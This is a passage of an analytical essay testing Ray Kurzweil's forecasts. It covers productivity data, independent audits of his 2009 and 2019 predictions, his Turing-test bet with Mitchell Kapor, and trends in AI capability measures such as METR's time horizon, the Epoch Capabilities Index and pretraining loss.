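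Even the trillion is probably too high. An hour on social media often replaces an hour of television or conversation, which the same method would also value at the minimum wage, so only the improvement over the earlier pastime is new. Radio, antibiotics and electric light also brought benefits that output figures missed, so uncounted benefits can explain a slowdown only if they are growing faster than they used to.

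Nordhaus reached a similar figure by a different method. Consumers buy only about a quarter of information technology, and their purchases amount to about 2.5 percent of output. If the statistics understated the improvement in these products by 10 percent a year, which he considers an upper limit, they would understate productivity growth by 0.25 points a year. His draft gives 0.025, but 10 percent of 2.5 is 0.25. Businesses buy the rest, and if their computers and software were improving faster than the statistics show, productivity should rise in the industries that use them, such as airlines. Nordhaus found no broad acceleration of this kind up to 2014.

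Kurzweil's explanation can be tested. If digital products bring ever larger uncounted benefits, the total amount people say in surveys that they would want to be paid to give them up should rise much faster than output. Stanford's lab plans to add such estimates to its tracker. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests another test. If companies could charge each customer what a service is worth to them, the uncounted benefits should turn into revenue and appear in output.

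Appealing to free digital goods becomes an immunising move when it can excuse any growth figure. Kurzweil's 2001 claim was about growth in measured output, the figure central bankers watch. Using the uncounted value of free goods to explain why the claim failed changes the measure, and if he also counted a future boom in measured output as confirmation, no result could go against him. To avoid this, he would have to choose a way of valuing free goods now and say how fast their value and measured output combined should grow. The foundation points out that the explanation is a problem for optimists too, because governments can't pay for pensions by taxing benefits that are never sold.

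### The productivity pickup since 2022

American productivity has recently grown faster. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. But quarterly figures are unreliable. The bureau's first estimate for the same quarter, reported a month earlier in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), was 1.3 points lower. Over the whole year, productivity rose by 2.4 percent.

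| Period | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |

Growth has recovered from a weak period and is now close to its long-run average. Labour's share of output fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947, leaving 47.3 percent for capital in the broad sense. At the pace Nordhaus found, capital's share would take another 70 years to reach 80 percent, so his estimate of about 2100 has hardly changed.

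Economists disagree about whether AI has contributed to productivity growth. The Congressional Budget Office first included an allowance for AI in its productivity forecast in February 2026. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that such optimism is premature. It says firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and have since let the surplus shrink. Output has grown at about its earlier pace, with far fewer additional hours of work.

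CSIS supports this by comparing industries. Those that had kept the most surplus labour later slowed their growth in hours the most. Six measures of exposure to AI, one of them built from about two million conversations with the chatbot Claude, did not predict which industries cut hours or became more productive. In the internet boom of 1995 to 2000, by contrast, output growth itself rose to about 5 percent a year. CSIS also cites a productivity measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. It grew by only 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026.

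*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a study by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), also finds that AI's effect on productivity has been small so far. They think the pickup in productivity probably reflects developments that began before generative AI spread. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

This is fairly good evidence that AI did not cause the pickup in productivity growth up to 2024. It is weaker evidence about the present, because the detailed industry data end in 2024, before AI systems could carry out long tasks on their own. If surplus labour explains the pickup, growth should soon fall back towards 1.5 percent, since firms can let go of surplus workers only once. If it stays at 2.4 percent or more until 2030, the sceptics will need another explanation.

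Optimists can appeal to the "productivity J-curve", which *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes. Firms that adopt a major new technology first have to reorganise and retrain, and the statistics don't count most of this as investment. Measured productivity is therefore lower at first and higher later. The idea is plausible, but without a date by which the gains should appear, weak growth and strong growth would both support it.

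### What would count as a trend break

The Foundation for American Innovation estimated how fast the American economy would have to grow before its growth no longer fit the existing trend. It fitted a simple textbook model to quarterly growth in output from late 2020 to 2025 and calculated ranges that should contain 99 percent of the values up to the end of 2027. A quarter of growth at an annual rate of 10 percent would fall well outside these ranges, but one at 5 percent would not. Elon Musk forecast double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, which would be strong evidence of a break from the trend if it happened. An OpenAI employee known as Roon forecast growth of just over 5 percent for 2027, but a single quarter at that rate would not be strong evidence.

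One exceptional quarter can also follow a recession or an epidemic, so detecting a lasting break requires a longer test. Yearly productivity growth in the United States has typically differed from its average by about 1.5 percentage points. A five-year average therefore has a typical error of 1.5/√5, or about 0.7 points, and adding two such errors to the long-run average of 2.2 percent gives 3.6 percent. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, which makes the true error larger, so 4 percent is a safer threshold. It is also higher than the growth rates of the 1960s and late 1990s booms.

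Five years of growth above 4 percent would show a shift to a higher rate, as has happened before. Kurzweil's double exponential requires more, since growth would have to be faster in each five-year period than in the one before. Explosive growth would be unmistakable, because at Nordhaus's threshold of 20 percent a year the economy would double in less than four years. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* cites a definition of transformative AI as AI that makes world output grow by 20 to 30 percent a year, about ten times the present rate.

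Some forecasts will be testable soon. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) estimates how different rates of AI progress would affect the American economy by 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, growth reaches 15 percent a year and labour's share of income drops from 60 to 45 percent. The labour share would fall by nearly four points a year, about eight times the pace Nordhaus measured, so the change should be visible in the data well before 2030.

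In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. With yearly fluctuations of 1.5 points, it would take about 36 years of data to tell an extra half point from chance.

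## Scoring dated predictions

The dates for many of Kurzweil's forecasts have passed. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in hundreds of short statements, on subjects from the weight of laptops to the conduct of wars. People who have scored Kurzweil's forecasts put his accuracy anywhere from 7 to 94 percent, even though dated predictions ought to be a good test of his claim that he can time technology.

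### Kurzweil's own score

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov suggested that seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 looked wrong. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108 predictions for that year and that 89 of them were "entirely correct". Another 13 were "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. He rated three as partially correct, two as about ten years off, and one, which he said was tongue in cheek, as wrong. If the first two groups count as hits, he was right 94 percent of the time.

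By October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for the same year from the same book. He rated 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong, so by his ratings 86 percent were entirely or essentially correct. The number of partially correct predictions had risen from 3 to 17 in nine months.

Other people have repeated such figures without checking them. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, the host described Kurzweil's early books as "96 percent, 98 percent accurate". When Alex Knapp of Forbes called the predictions for 2009 mostly inaccurate, Kurzweil replied within a day. He called Knapp's headline "itself blatantly inaccurate" and referred readers to the longer count. His reply appears in 33rd Square's *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012).

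Kurzweil's main complaint about his critics, selection bias, is fair. A list of seven failures can't show how often he was right, and one critic listed only three correct predictions and five false ones. Finding a hit rate requires scoring every prediction or a random sample, and the result still depends on how the scorer interprets each prediction.

### Three predictions, word by word

The science journalist John Rennie argued in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010) that most of Kurzweil's predictions had so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable".

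*Disappearing computers.* In February 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010, becoming small enough to fit into clothing and writing images directly onto the retina. Taken literally, this was false. It could also mean, more loosely, that phones and other small devices would take over much of what computers did. But in that sense computers had already disappeared when he spoke, since the BlackBerry smartphone and the Palm-based Treo had both come out in 2002.

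*Three-dimensional chips.* Kurzweil predicted that such chips would be "commonly used" in 2009. He told Anissimov that many if not most semiconductors were already three-dimensional. In his October report he claimed this only of most chips made for image sensors and tiny mechanical devices. Rennie cited a forecast from a 2008 market survey that three-dimensional chips would make up about a quarter of the memory market by 2015, and 6 percent of the market for other chips. Kurzweil's report includes a similar forecast of 6 percent for 2015. Chips expected to reach 6 percent of the market in 2015 were not in common use in 2009, except in a few niches.

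*Translating telephones.* Kurzweil also predicted that people who spoke different languages would commonly use translation software to talk by phone. He rated this as correct, although he wrote that no such product was on sale as of June 2009. His evidence was smartphone apps such as Jibbigo, a Spanish–English translator released that October. He conceded that one could argue about how "common" their use was, but said he had never predicted they would be ubiquitous. Calling the use of a two-month-old product common stretches the meaning of the word.

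According to an editor's note on Rennie's article, Kurzweil objected to the piece and emphasized the word "foolproof", which an editor had inserted. His fuller defence is that critics misread his predictions by applying today's marketing categories, and he is sometimes right. For example, he predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, which is true if phones, cameras and music players count as computers, as they reasonably can.

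In other cases Kurzweil interprets his predictions very loosely. As evidence that computers are commonly embedded in clothing, he mentions a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies, and he rates this as essentially correct. He gets close to a dozen by counting the printer on the desk, and he expects to pass that number soon by counting each processor core separately.

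A reading of a prediction is too loose if the prediction was already true under that reading when it was made. For example, Kurzweil defends his prediction of displays that project images into the eye by saying that some existed in 2009, but pilots were already using head-mounted displays in 1999.

### The independent audits

In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studies AI predictions, divided Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked other people to score them. Nine volunteers rated as many as they liked on a five-point scale of true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false. A separate group on Youtopia, a website where volunteers earned points for good deeds, rated the statements much more harshly.

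In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 1999 predictions about 2019. Thirty-four volunteers gave 3,078 ratings of 105 statements. They marked half of the statements false outright, including nearly everything about virtual reality.

In 2022, the programmer Dan Luu reviewed the records of well-known futurists. For Kurzweil, he used the list of predictions on Wikipedia that an admirer had cited to support the 86 percent figure. The list draws on several books and covers dates from 1985 to 2019. Luu found that 4 of the 59 predictions he could rate were correct.

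| Scorer | What they scored | True or nearly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 statements for 2019 | 24% | 65% |
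| Luu | 59 predictions for 1985 to 2019 | 7% | 93% |

All of the independent scores are far below Kurzweil's, but each has weaknesses. Luu worked alone and left a few predictions unrated because he thought the overall record was too poor for them to matter. An auditor should decide which predictions to rate before seeing any results.

Luu criticises how Armstrong added up the ratings. The percentages are shares of all ratings, and because volunteers could skip statements, those with more ratings count for more. This is a serious problem for the 2009 audit, which has about three ratings per statement. It matters less for the 2019 audit, where 24 of the 34 volunteers rated every statement.

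Luu prefers to average the ratings of each statement, which makes 3 of the 105 statements for 2019 true, or 3 percent instead of 12. But averaging pulls both high and low scores towards the middle. The share of false statements also drops, from 50 percent to 30, so Luu's method does not simply make Kurzweil look worse.

Armstrong's volunteers agreed with one another moderately well. On the five-point scale, the standard deviation of a statement's ratings averaged 0.97. It would be 0 if everyone agreed, 1.4 if the ratings were spread evenly, and 2 if half were "true" and half "false". The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they marked false. Most of them read LessWrong, a forum whose members follow AI closely, so they may share some biases.

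### Why the scores differ so much

Lateness explains only a small part of the gap between Kurzweil's score of 86 percent and the volunteers' score of 42 percent for the same year. If the 12 predictions that he expected to come true a little later don't count as correct, his score drops to 78 percent. Nearly all of the remaining difference must come from how the scorers divided up and interpreted the predictions.

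Splitting a prediction into parts can raise or lower the score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, for a score of 50 percent, although the second half only said that local roads would stay the same. Scoring such sentences as a whole is stricter because every part must be right. If a prediction has three independent parts, each with a 70 percent chance of being right, the whole has only a 34 percent chance.

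Luu scored each compound prediction as a whole. He marked false the prediction that people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books, because only the part about book-sized computers had come true. This follows the wording, but it can hide a success. Kurzweil predicted that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use by 2019. Luu marked this false because of the "and". Genetic algorithms had remained a niche, but neural networks had become the basis of modern AI.

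Words such as "common", "typical" and "most" cause similar trouble. Someone who takes "common" to mean "on sale" will score a prediction very differently from someone who takes it to mean "owned by most people". A forecaster can avoid the ambiguity by giving a number, such as 10 percent of phone users.

Kurzweil justifies his grace period by saying that his predictions were for decades rather than single years. But a short delay can be a large error when the quantity grows exponentially. He expected a supercomputer to reach 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. IBM planned to start up a machine that fast, Sequoia, in 2012, and he called his prediction a few years off. In late 2010, the world's fastest computer still ran at only about an eighth of the predicted speed.

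A grace period also needs an end date. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. By 2016, according to Luu, he expected this to happen around 2029. Kurzweil has kept his date for the Singularity, but he postponed this one by about 18 years over a 15-year period.

Some of his supporters say he is basically right but about ten years early, which can be tested. If he is always ten years early, most of the predictions for 2019 should be true by 2029. If change takes twice as long as he expects, they should come true around 2039, because he made them twenty years ahead. However, most of these predictions will stay true once they come true, so the score will rise over time under almost any theory of technology.

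Allowing a prediction more time can even turn a miss into a hit by accident. Kurzweil expected most teaching to happen remotely by 2019. That was false in 2019 but became true in many countries for part of 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

### How much a correct prediction proves

Even a score of 86 percent would not establish the law of accelerating returns, because rival views may have made the same outcomes almost as likely. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

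P(outcome | law) / P(outcome | rival view).

Kurzweil predicted that portable computers would become lighter and thinner. If the law made this 99 percent likely, and a forecaster who expected only ordinary progress would have given it 95 percent, the likelihood ratio is 1.04, so the hit is almost worthless as evidence. Fifty independent hits of this kind would multiply the odds in favour of the law by about eight. A single miss would divide them by five, because a miss had a 1 percent chance under the law and a 5 percent chance under the rival view. Kurzweil's hits are also far from independent, because many of them follow from the continued shrinking of electronics.

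A bold prediction that comes true can be much stronger evidence. If an outcome had a 60 percent chance under the law and only 5 percent under the rival view, one hit would multiply the odds in favor of the law by twelve. But Kurzweil's hits tend to be safe predictions. Luu found that the correct ones included continued economic growth without a global collapse, and wide use of cochlear implants, which doctors were already fitting in 1999. Of the predictions for 2019, Armstrong's volunteers gave the highest score to the one that the human underclass would still be an issue.

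Kurzweil's admirers often mention his 1990 prediction that portable computers would give people wireless access to international networks of libraries and databases. Rennie points out that the French were already using almost three million Minitel terminals by 1987 to look up phone numbers and talk to strangers. In the United States, about 40 online services had 750,000 customers. But the newspaper article that reported the French figure also called an online society in America "illusory". Some informed people expected it to fail there, so Kurzweil deserves more credit than Rennie gives him. The prediction's success is still weak evidence for acceleration, because steadily falling prices and a better program for finding information would have been enough to make it come true.

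Accuracy alone can also mislead in the other direction. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled public bets, mostly by betting against people who expected something dramatic. His record shows good judgement but is little evidence of how technology develops.

A fairer comparison would require other people's forecasts of the same things, made at the same time. One reader of Armstrong's audit remembered reading the 1999 book in high school and marking agreement or disagreement in the margins. A few hundred copies marked this way would have shown which predictions were surprising.

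Sceptics can also make predictions that are easy to score. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a table of predictions on 1 January 2018 and has reviewed it every year. He predicts that an event will happen "no earlier than" one date, "by" another, or both. He is wrong if the event happens before the first date or has not happened by the second.

### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

Kurzweil has made one prediction with terms as clear as these. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor made a 20,000-dollar bet on the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a person in a written conversation. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950. Kurzweil bet that a computer or machine intelligence would pass it by 2029, and Kapor bet that none would. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) names the charities that would receive the money.

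Turing left most of the details open, and many people have claimed a pass on easy terms. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out much stricter rules. Three judges each chat for two hours with the computer and for two hours with each of three people, which makes 24 hours of interviews. Everyone may invent a life story. The computer must then meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges take it for a human.
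- The judges rank all four from least to most human, and the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

Even if the judges could not tell the computer from the people at all, it would sometimes fail the second condition because chance had put it in third or fourth place. Each session includes at least three such trials, and under the published rules a committee decides how to combine the results. Kurzweil and Kapor each have a seat on the committee and choose the third member together. The deadline is the end of 2029.

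As of December 2026, the deadline is three years away. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute chats took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. But Kurzweil's judges have 24 times as long, and the committee can choose judges who know what to look for. In September 2025, 524 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* (2020) put the chance that an AI would pass on these terms at 85 percent.

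Kurzweil has not tried to claim success on weak evidence. When the chatbot Eugene Goostman supposedly passed a Turing test in 2014, he posted a transcript to show how poorly it performed. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims.

Kurzweil has been less strict about the deadline. In a film he made about the Singularity, a computer fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He accepts that Kapor would then win their bet, but argues that his own vision would still be "essentially correct", because his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries.

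This is a reasonable point about evidence, and forecasters can make it precise by assigning probabilities to date ranges, so that a near miss earns some credit but an unlimited delay does not. Suppose an optimist gives a 50 percent chance that a computer passes by the end of 2029, 30 percent that the first pass comes from 2030 to 2034, and 20 percent that it comes later or never. A sceptic gives 5, 5 and 90 percent. If a computer first passes in 2033, the optimist did better, having given that period six times the sceptic's probability, even though the optimist thought an earlier pass more likely. If no computer has passed by the end of 2034, the sceptic did better by a factor of 4.5.

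The bet covers only part of Kurzweil's forecast that AI will match every human ability by 2029. A computer could pass for a person in a chat without being able to repair a roof or run a laboratory. Kapor could therefore lose the bet even if the broader forecast fails.

### Where the 2029 date came from

The 2029 date has held up much better than most of the predictions for 2009 and 2019. When Kurzweil and Kapor made their bet, many AI researchers thought human-level AI was several generations away. Even in 2016, the researchers whom Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047. Metaculus forecasters expected an AI to pass a long and demanding Turing test in April 2029.

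It is too early to say whether Kurzweil was right, but he came closer to today's expectations than most experts did. He bet money on the date in 2002 and in 2010 called it one of his key predictions, so this is not a lucky hit chosen in hindsight. In 2020, a reader of Armstrong's audit noticed that Kurzweil had generally done better on software than on hardware and biology. Speech recognition and translation had become good enough for everyday use only a few years earlier, and the methods of 1999 gave little reason to expect that.

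Kurzweil's predicted date for human-level intelligence is weaker evidence for the law than for his judgement. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* describes how he derived it in 2005. He expected cheap hardware to match the brain's computing capacity. He also argued that brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year, that databases of brain scans were doubling too, and that models of the brain would soon follow. Engineers would then have the hardware and software for human-level intelligence by the end of the 2020s.

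Neither part of this argument has worked out as he described. Computing power per dollar has fallen far behind his formula, and $1,000 worth may not match his estimate of the brain's computing power until about 2037. AI companies made up for this by spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train a single model. They also developed the software without a detailed model of the brain.

The simpler idea that machines would become intelligent once enough computing power was available did hold up. It doesn't require progress to accelerate, or a law that covers all of evolution. Vinge's forecast of superhuman intelligence by 2030 rested on the same idea. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, that will therefore favour both men over those who expected it much later, but it won't show that Kurzweil's law adds anything to Vinge's argument.

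## Measures of AI capability

The price-performance of computing has stopped accelerating, but AI progress still seems to be accelerating. Two widely used measures of AI capability have risen faster since 2024 than before, and models' ability to predict text has improved faster since early 2026. This is the strongest current evidence that a technology's growth rate can still rise.

### METR's time horizon

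METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR measures it. Software engineers attempt 228 programming tasks, typically about four times each, and the average time of their successful attempts becomes the task's length. For 29 percent of the tasks METR has no usable timings and relies on an expert's estimate. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's results:

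ln[p/(1 − p)] = α − β·log₂ t.

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. The chance is one half when the right-hand side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. If α = 6 and β = 1, for example, the horizon is 64 minutes, and the model would succeed on 95 percent of 8-minute tasks and 5 percent of tasks that take eight and a half hours.

According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), GPT-2, a 2019 model, had a time horizon of two seconds. GPT-4 reached about four minutes in 2023. In November 2026, METR published an update that uses much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

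METR's first estimate of the doubling time, in March 2025, was seven months. According to the writer Poleg, METR's fits by April 2026 gave 188 days (about six months) for the whole record and 129 days (about four months) for models released since 2023. Faisal puts the latest figure at 3.6 months.

These figures depend partly on the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR enlarged its task collection in January 2026, the doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 to 89 days, making progress look about a fifth faster. The estimated time horizons for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while the one for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human timings and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor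 of 2.3 in either direction, which is about four months of progress at the current pace.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An ordinary benchmark is useful only for a few years, because early models fail nearly all of its questions and later ones answer nearly all of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one scale with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different tests. In its simplest form, the chance that a model with ability θ succeeds on a question of difficulty b is

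p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The method estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, it works even though no model has taken every test.

The data determine only the models' relative positions, so Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The record was 154 in November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. In its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported 174 points for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, above the earlier trend of about 14 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later.

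A model can achieve a record score and still not be a competent employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested these two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff.

### How the forecasts of 2025 turned out

METR's March 2025 report also said that progress might have sped up in 2024, with the horizon doubling every three to five months. *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six models supported this. The table projects each rate forward 19 months from April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes.

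| Assumed doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 10 hours |
| 5 months | 21 hours |
| 4 months | 41 hours |
| 3 months | 124 hours |
| Actual | About 40 hours |

The long-run trend across the whole record predicted a value that was too low by a factor of four. A doubling every four months was almost exactly right, even though that rate was based on only six models.

Other forecasts have also been too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 40 hours as the 80th percentile. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was already near 12 hours early in the year. Models have since reached a working week, which is at or beyond that 80th percentile, a result that a well-calibrated forecaster should see one time in five.

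The boldest forecast, by contrast, overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, included a curve on which the horizon's doubling time keeps shrinking. According to a comment on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), this curve put the horizon for 80 percent success at four hours by the end of 2025. In August, GPT-5 had an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes and a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Opus 4.5, released in November, had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in METR's original estimate. If the ratio between the two horizons was the same as for GPT-5, its 80 percent horizon was about 53 minutes, less than a quarter of the forecast.

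Sceptics did no better. Ge and colleagues did not rule out an exponential, but they fitted an S-curve to the time horizon with its midpoint in June 2025, when the record was under two hours. If the curve is meant to describe the horizon in hours, it should level off at under four hours, far below a working week.

A forecaster who added 14 points to the ECI record of November 2025 would have predicted a record of 168 for November 2026. The actual record was six points higher, or about five months of progress at 14 points a year. Some of the difference may be measurement error, since the confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro alone ran from 151.5 to 158.4.

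METR's first forecast, that AI models would be able to do tasks that take a person a month sometime between 2027 and 2031, cannot be checked yet. Month-long tasks are two doublings beyond week-long tasks, so models would be able to do them in mid-2027 if task length keeps doubling at the current pace, or in early 2028 at the earlier pace.

### How to test for a trend break

A few points above an old trend line may be noise. To find out, a statistician compares a line with one slope to a line that bends at some date τ:

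- One slope: y = a + b·t
- Two slopes: y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

The constant c is the change in slope. The second line can never fit worse than the first, because setting c to zero turns it into the first. A reader of *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* objected to such a comparison for this reason, noting that an extra parameter can always be adjusted to fit the last data point.

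A fair comparison therefore penalises extra parameters. One common score, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), is

BIC = n·ln(S/n) + k·ln n,

where n is the number of data points, S the sum of squared errors and k the number of parameters. The lower score wins. The bent line has two more parameters, c and τ. With 13 data points, it wins only if it reduces S by at least a third.

Searching for the date of a break also raises the risk of a false alarm. Suppose a test for a break at one date raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time. If someone tries ten dates and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40 percent. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5 percent. One remedy is to simulate many series that have no break, search each of them in the same way, and count how often the search finds a break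 as large as the one in the real data.

Another remedy is a hindcast, which fits curves to earlier data and scores them on later data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to each of four measures and scored them mainly on the following six months. Accelerating curves predicted better than a straight line on three measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The best predictor was a pair of separate lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Progress was two to three times as fast among reasoning models as among ordinary models.

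This is good evidence that AI progress sped up, but weaker evidence about the shape of the curve. Several other accelerating curves performed nearly as well. The winning pair of lines also had an unfair advantage, because the researchers already knew that reasoning models had mattered. The first forecasts for the ECI used data up to June 2024, when nobody could have drawn the second line because OpenAI did not release its first reasoning model until about three months later.

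A single straight line predicted best on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained their models for such conditions, but it also had only about a year of earlier data in which to look for a break.

### How the scale can create acceleration

Suppose the best score on an index is 10, 20, 30 and 40 in four successive years. Someone could equally well publish the squares of these scores, or their square roots.

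| Scale | Scores | Yearly gains | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 10, 10, 10 | Steady |
| Squared | 100, 400, 900, 1,600 | 300, 500, 700 | Accelerating |
| Square root | 3.2, 4.5, 5.5, 6.3 | 1.3, 1.0, 0.8 | Slowing |

All three scales rank the models in the same order. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks can show little more than this ranking, and that a ranking can't show whether progress is accelerating.

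On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the apparent slowdown depends heavily on the scale used. The newsletter Understanding AI lists scores of 43.9 percent for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 88.7 for GPT-4o in 2024. Guessing yields 25 percent, and errors in the questions limit legitimate scores to about 93. In percentage points, the yearly gain fell from 14.2 to 2.3, or to about a sixth. If each score is converted to the natural logarithm of its distance above 25 divided by its distance below 93, the yearly gain fell from 1.06 to 0.47, or to a little under half.

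The time horizon has the advantage of being measured in an external unit, human working time, but equal multiples of that time are not equal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models passed through this easier range around 2024, which may account for part of the speed-up that year, but it can't explain why the horizon has kept doubling every few months since.

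Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the ECI's growth rate rose by 90 percent from April 2024 and the time horizon's by 40 percent from October 2024. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* warns that the two measures may agree because they share a flaw in measurement.

The records of individual companies make it less likely that a stretched scale explains the acceleration in the ECI. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024, but Anthropic's did not until late 2025. If the scale were stretched at around 130 points, both companies' models should have appeared to improve faster as they passed that score.

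### The fall in pretraining loss

A language model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Its loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 0.69 means the model is on average as uncertain as someone calling a coin toss.

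*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published by OpenAI's chief scientist on 22 November 2026, reports loss on the company's own computer code for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted a line with one bend to the data and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At those rates, loss fell more in the nine months after the bend than in the three years before it.

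The usual scaling laws make this more surprising. They have the form

L = L₀ + A·C^(−α),

where L is the loss, C the computing power used in training, L₀ a floor, and A and α constants. If C grows exponentially, the distance to the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the yearly fall in loss should get smaller.

The factor of seven is uncertain, however. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR gets anything from four to ten, depending on how it fits the trend. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) relays concerns that OpenAI used little test data and may not have corrected for a change, introduced with GPT-4o in 2024, in how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the change would have hidden some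 of the progress before 2026 and made the later bend look sharper.

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was nearly flat. Only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, because Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

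### Kaplan's objections

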